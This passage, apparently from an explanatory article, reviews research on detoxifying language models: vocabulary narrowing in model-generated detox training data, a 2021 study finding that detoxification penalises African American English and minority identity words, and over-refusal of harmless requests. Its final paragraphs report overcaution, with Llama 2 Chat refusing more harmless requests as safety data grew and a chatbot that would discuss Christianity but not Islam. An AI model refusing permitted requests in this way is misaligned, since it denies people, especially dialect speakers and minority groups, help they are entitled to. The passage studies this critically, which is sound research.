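Some of this difference is in the amount of profanity rather than its variety. The models were prompted to add profanity if possible, and they did. In each dataset, the most common term's share of all uses of the top five terms was 42% for people, 41% for Llama 3 8B and 56% for Qwen3-32B. By this measure, only Qwen3-32B was more repetitive than people.

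Detoxifiers trained on the models' sentences scored 0.43 to 0.46 on a combined measure of quality, compared with 0.48 for one trained on human sentences. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' narrower vocabulary, but their results support this only weakly. Of the detoxifiers trained on synthetic versions of the ParaDetox sentences, the best was trained on those from Cogito v1, which used just 310 different terms. When the models rewrote negative film reviews instead, they used up to 386 terms, but the detoxifiers trained on those rewrites scored no more than 0.36.

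The experiment also doesn't show that post-training caused the narrowing. Pletenev and colleagues used a decoding method that discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which would remove rarer insults from any model's output. Testing base models on the same sentences and examples, with the same decoding, would help separate the effect of post-training from that of decoding.

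### Dialect and identity words

Detoxification can also suppress harmless text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. PPLM and GeDi used a second model to steer each word choice. The fourth method generated ten texts and kept the least toxic.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is an average per token, so the difference compounds with length. Over ten tokens, the probability of the tweets mentioning minorities would fall by a factor about 1,300 times larger than for the other tweets.

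Detoxification also made the models worse at handling African American English. The researchers measured perplexity on pairs of tweets that expressed the same content in each dialect, so differences in subject couldn't explain a gap in perplexity. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the others. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations tended to drift off topic, especially when the prompt was in African American English.

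Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so both the dialect and the identity words become associated with the toxic label. If toxicity is measured with a classifier that has the same bias, the measured rate would fall when the model produces less of this harmless text.

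The four methods don't include the preference training that assistants now go through, and GPT-2 is an old model. But a reward model trained on biased judgments could learn the same associations. Assistants can also over-correct by refusing to discuss some topics. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Meta found that Llama 2 Chat refused more harmless requests as the amount of safety data in its training grew. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused a much higher share of 210 harmless requests chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as one for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A low overall rate doesn't rule out a problem with one dialect or group, since requests in African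 American English, for example, may be a small part of a test. To find such a problem, researchers would need to send the same harmless request in African American English and Standard American English and compare how often the assistant refuses, changes the subject or misunderstands.
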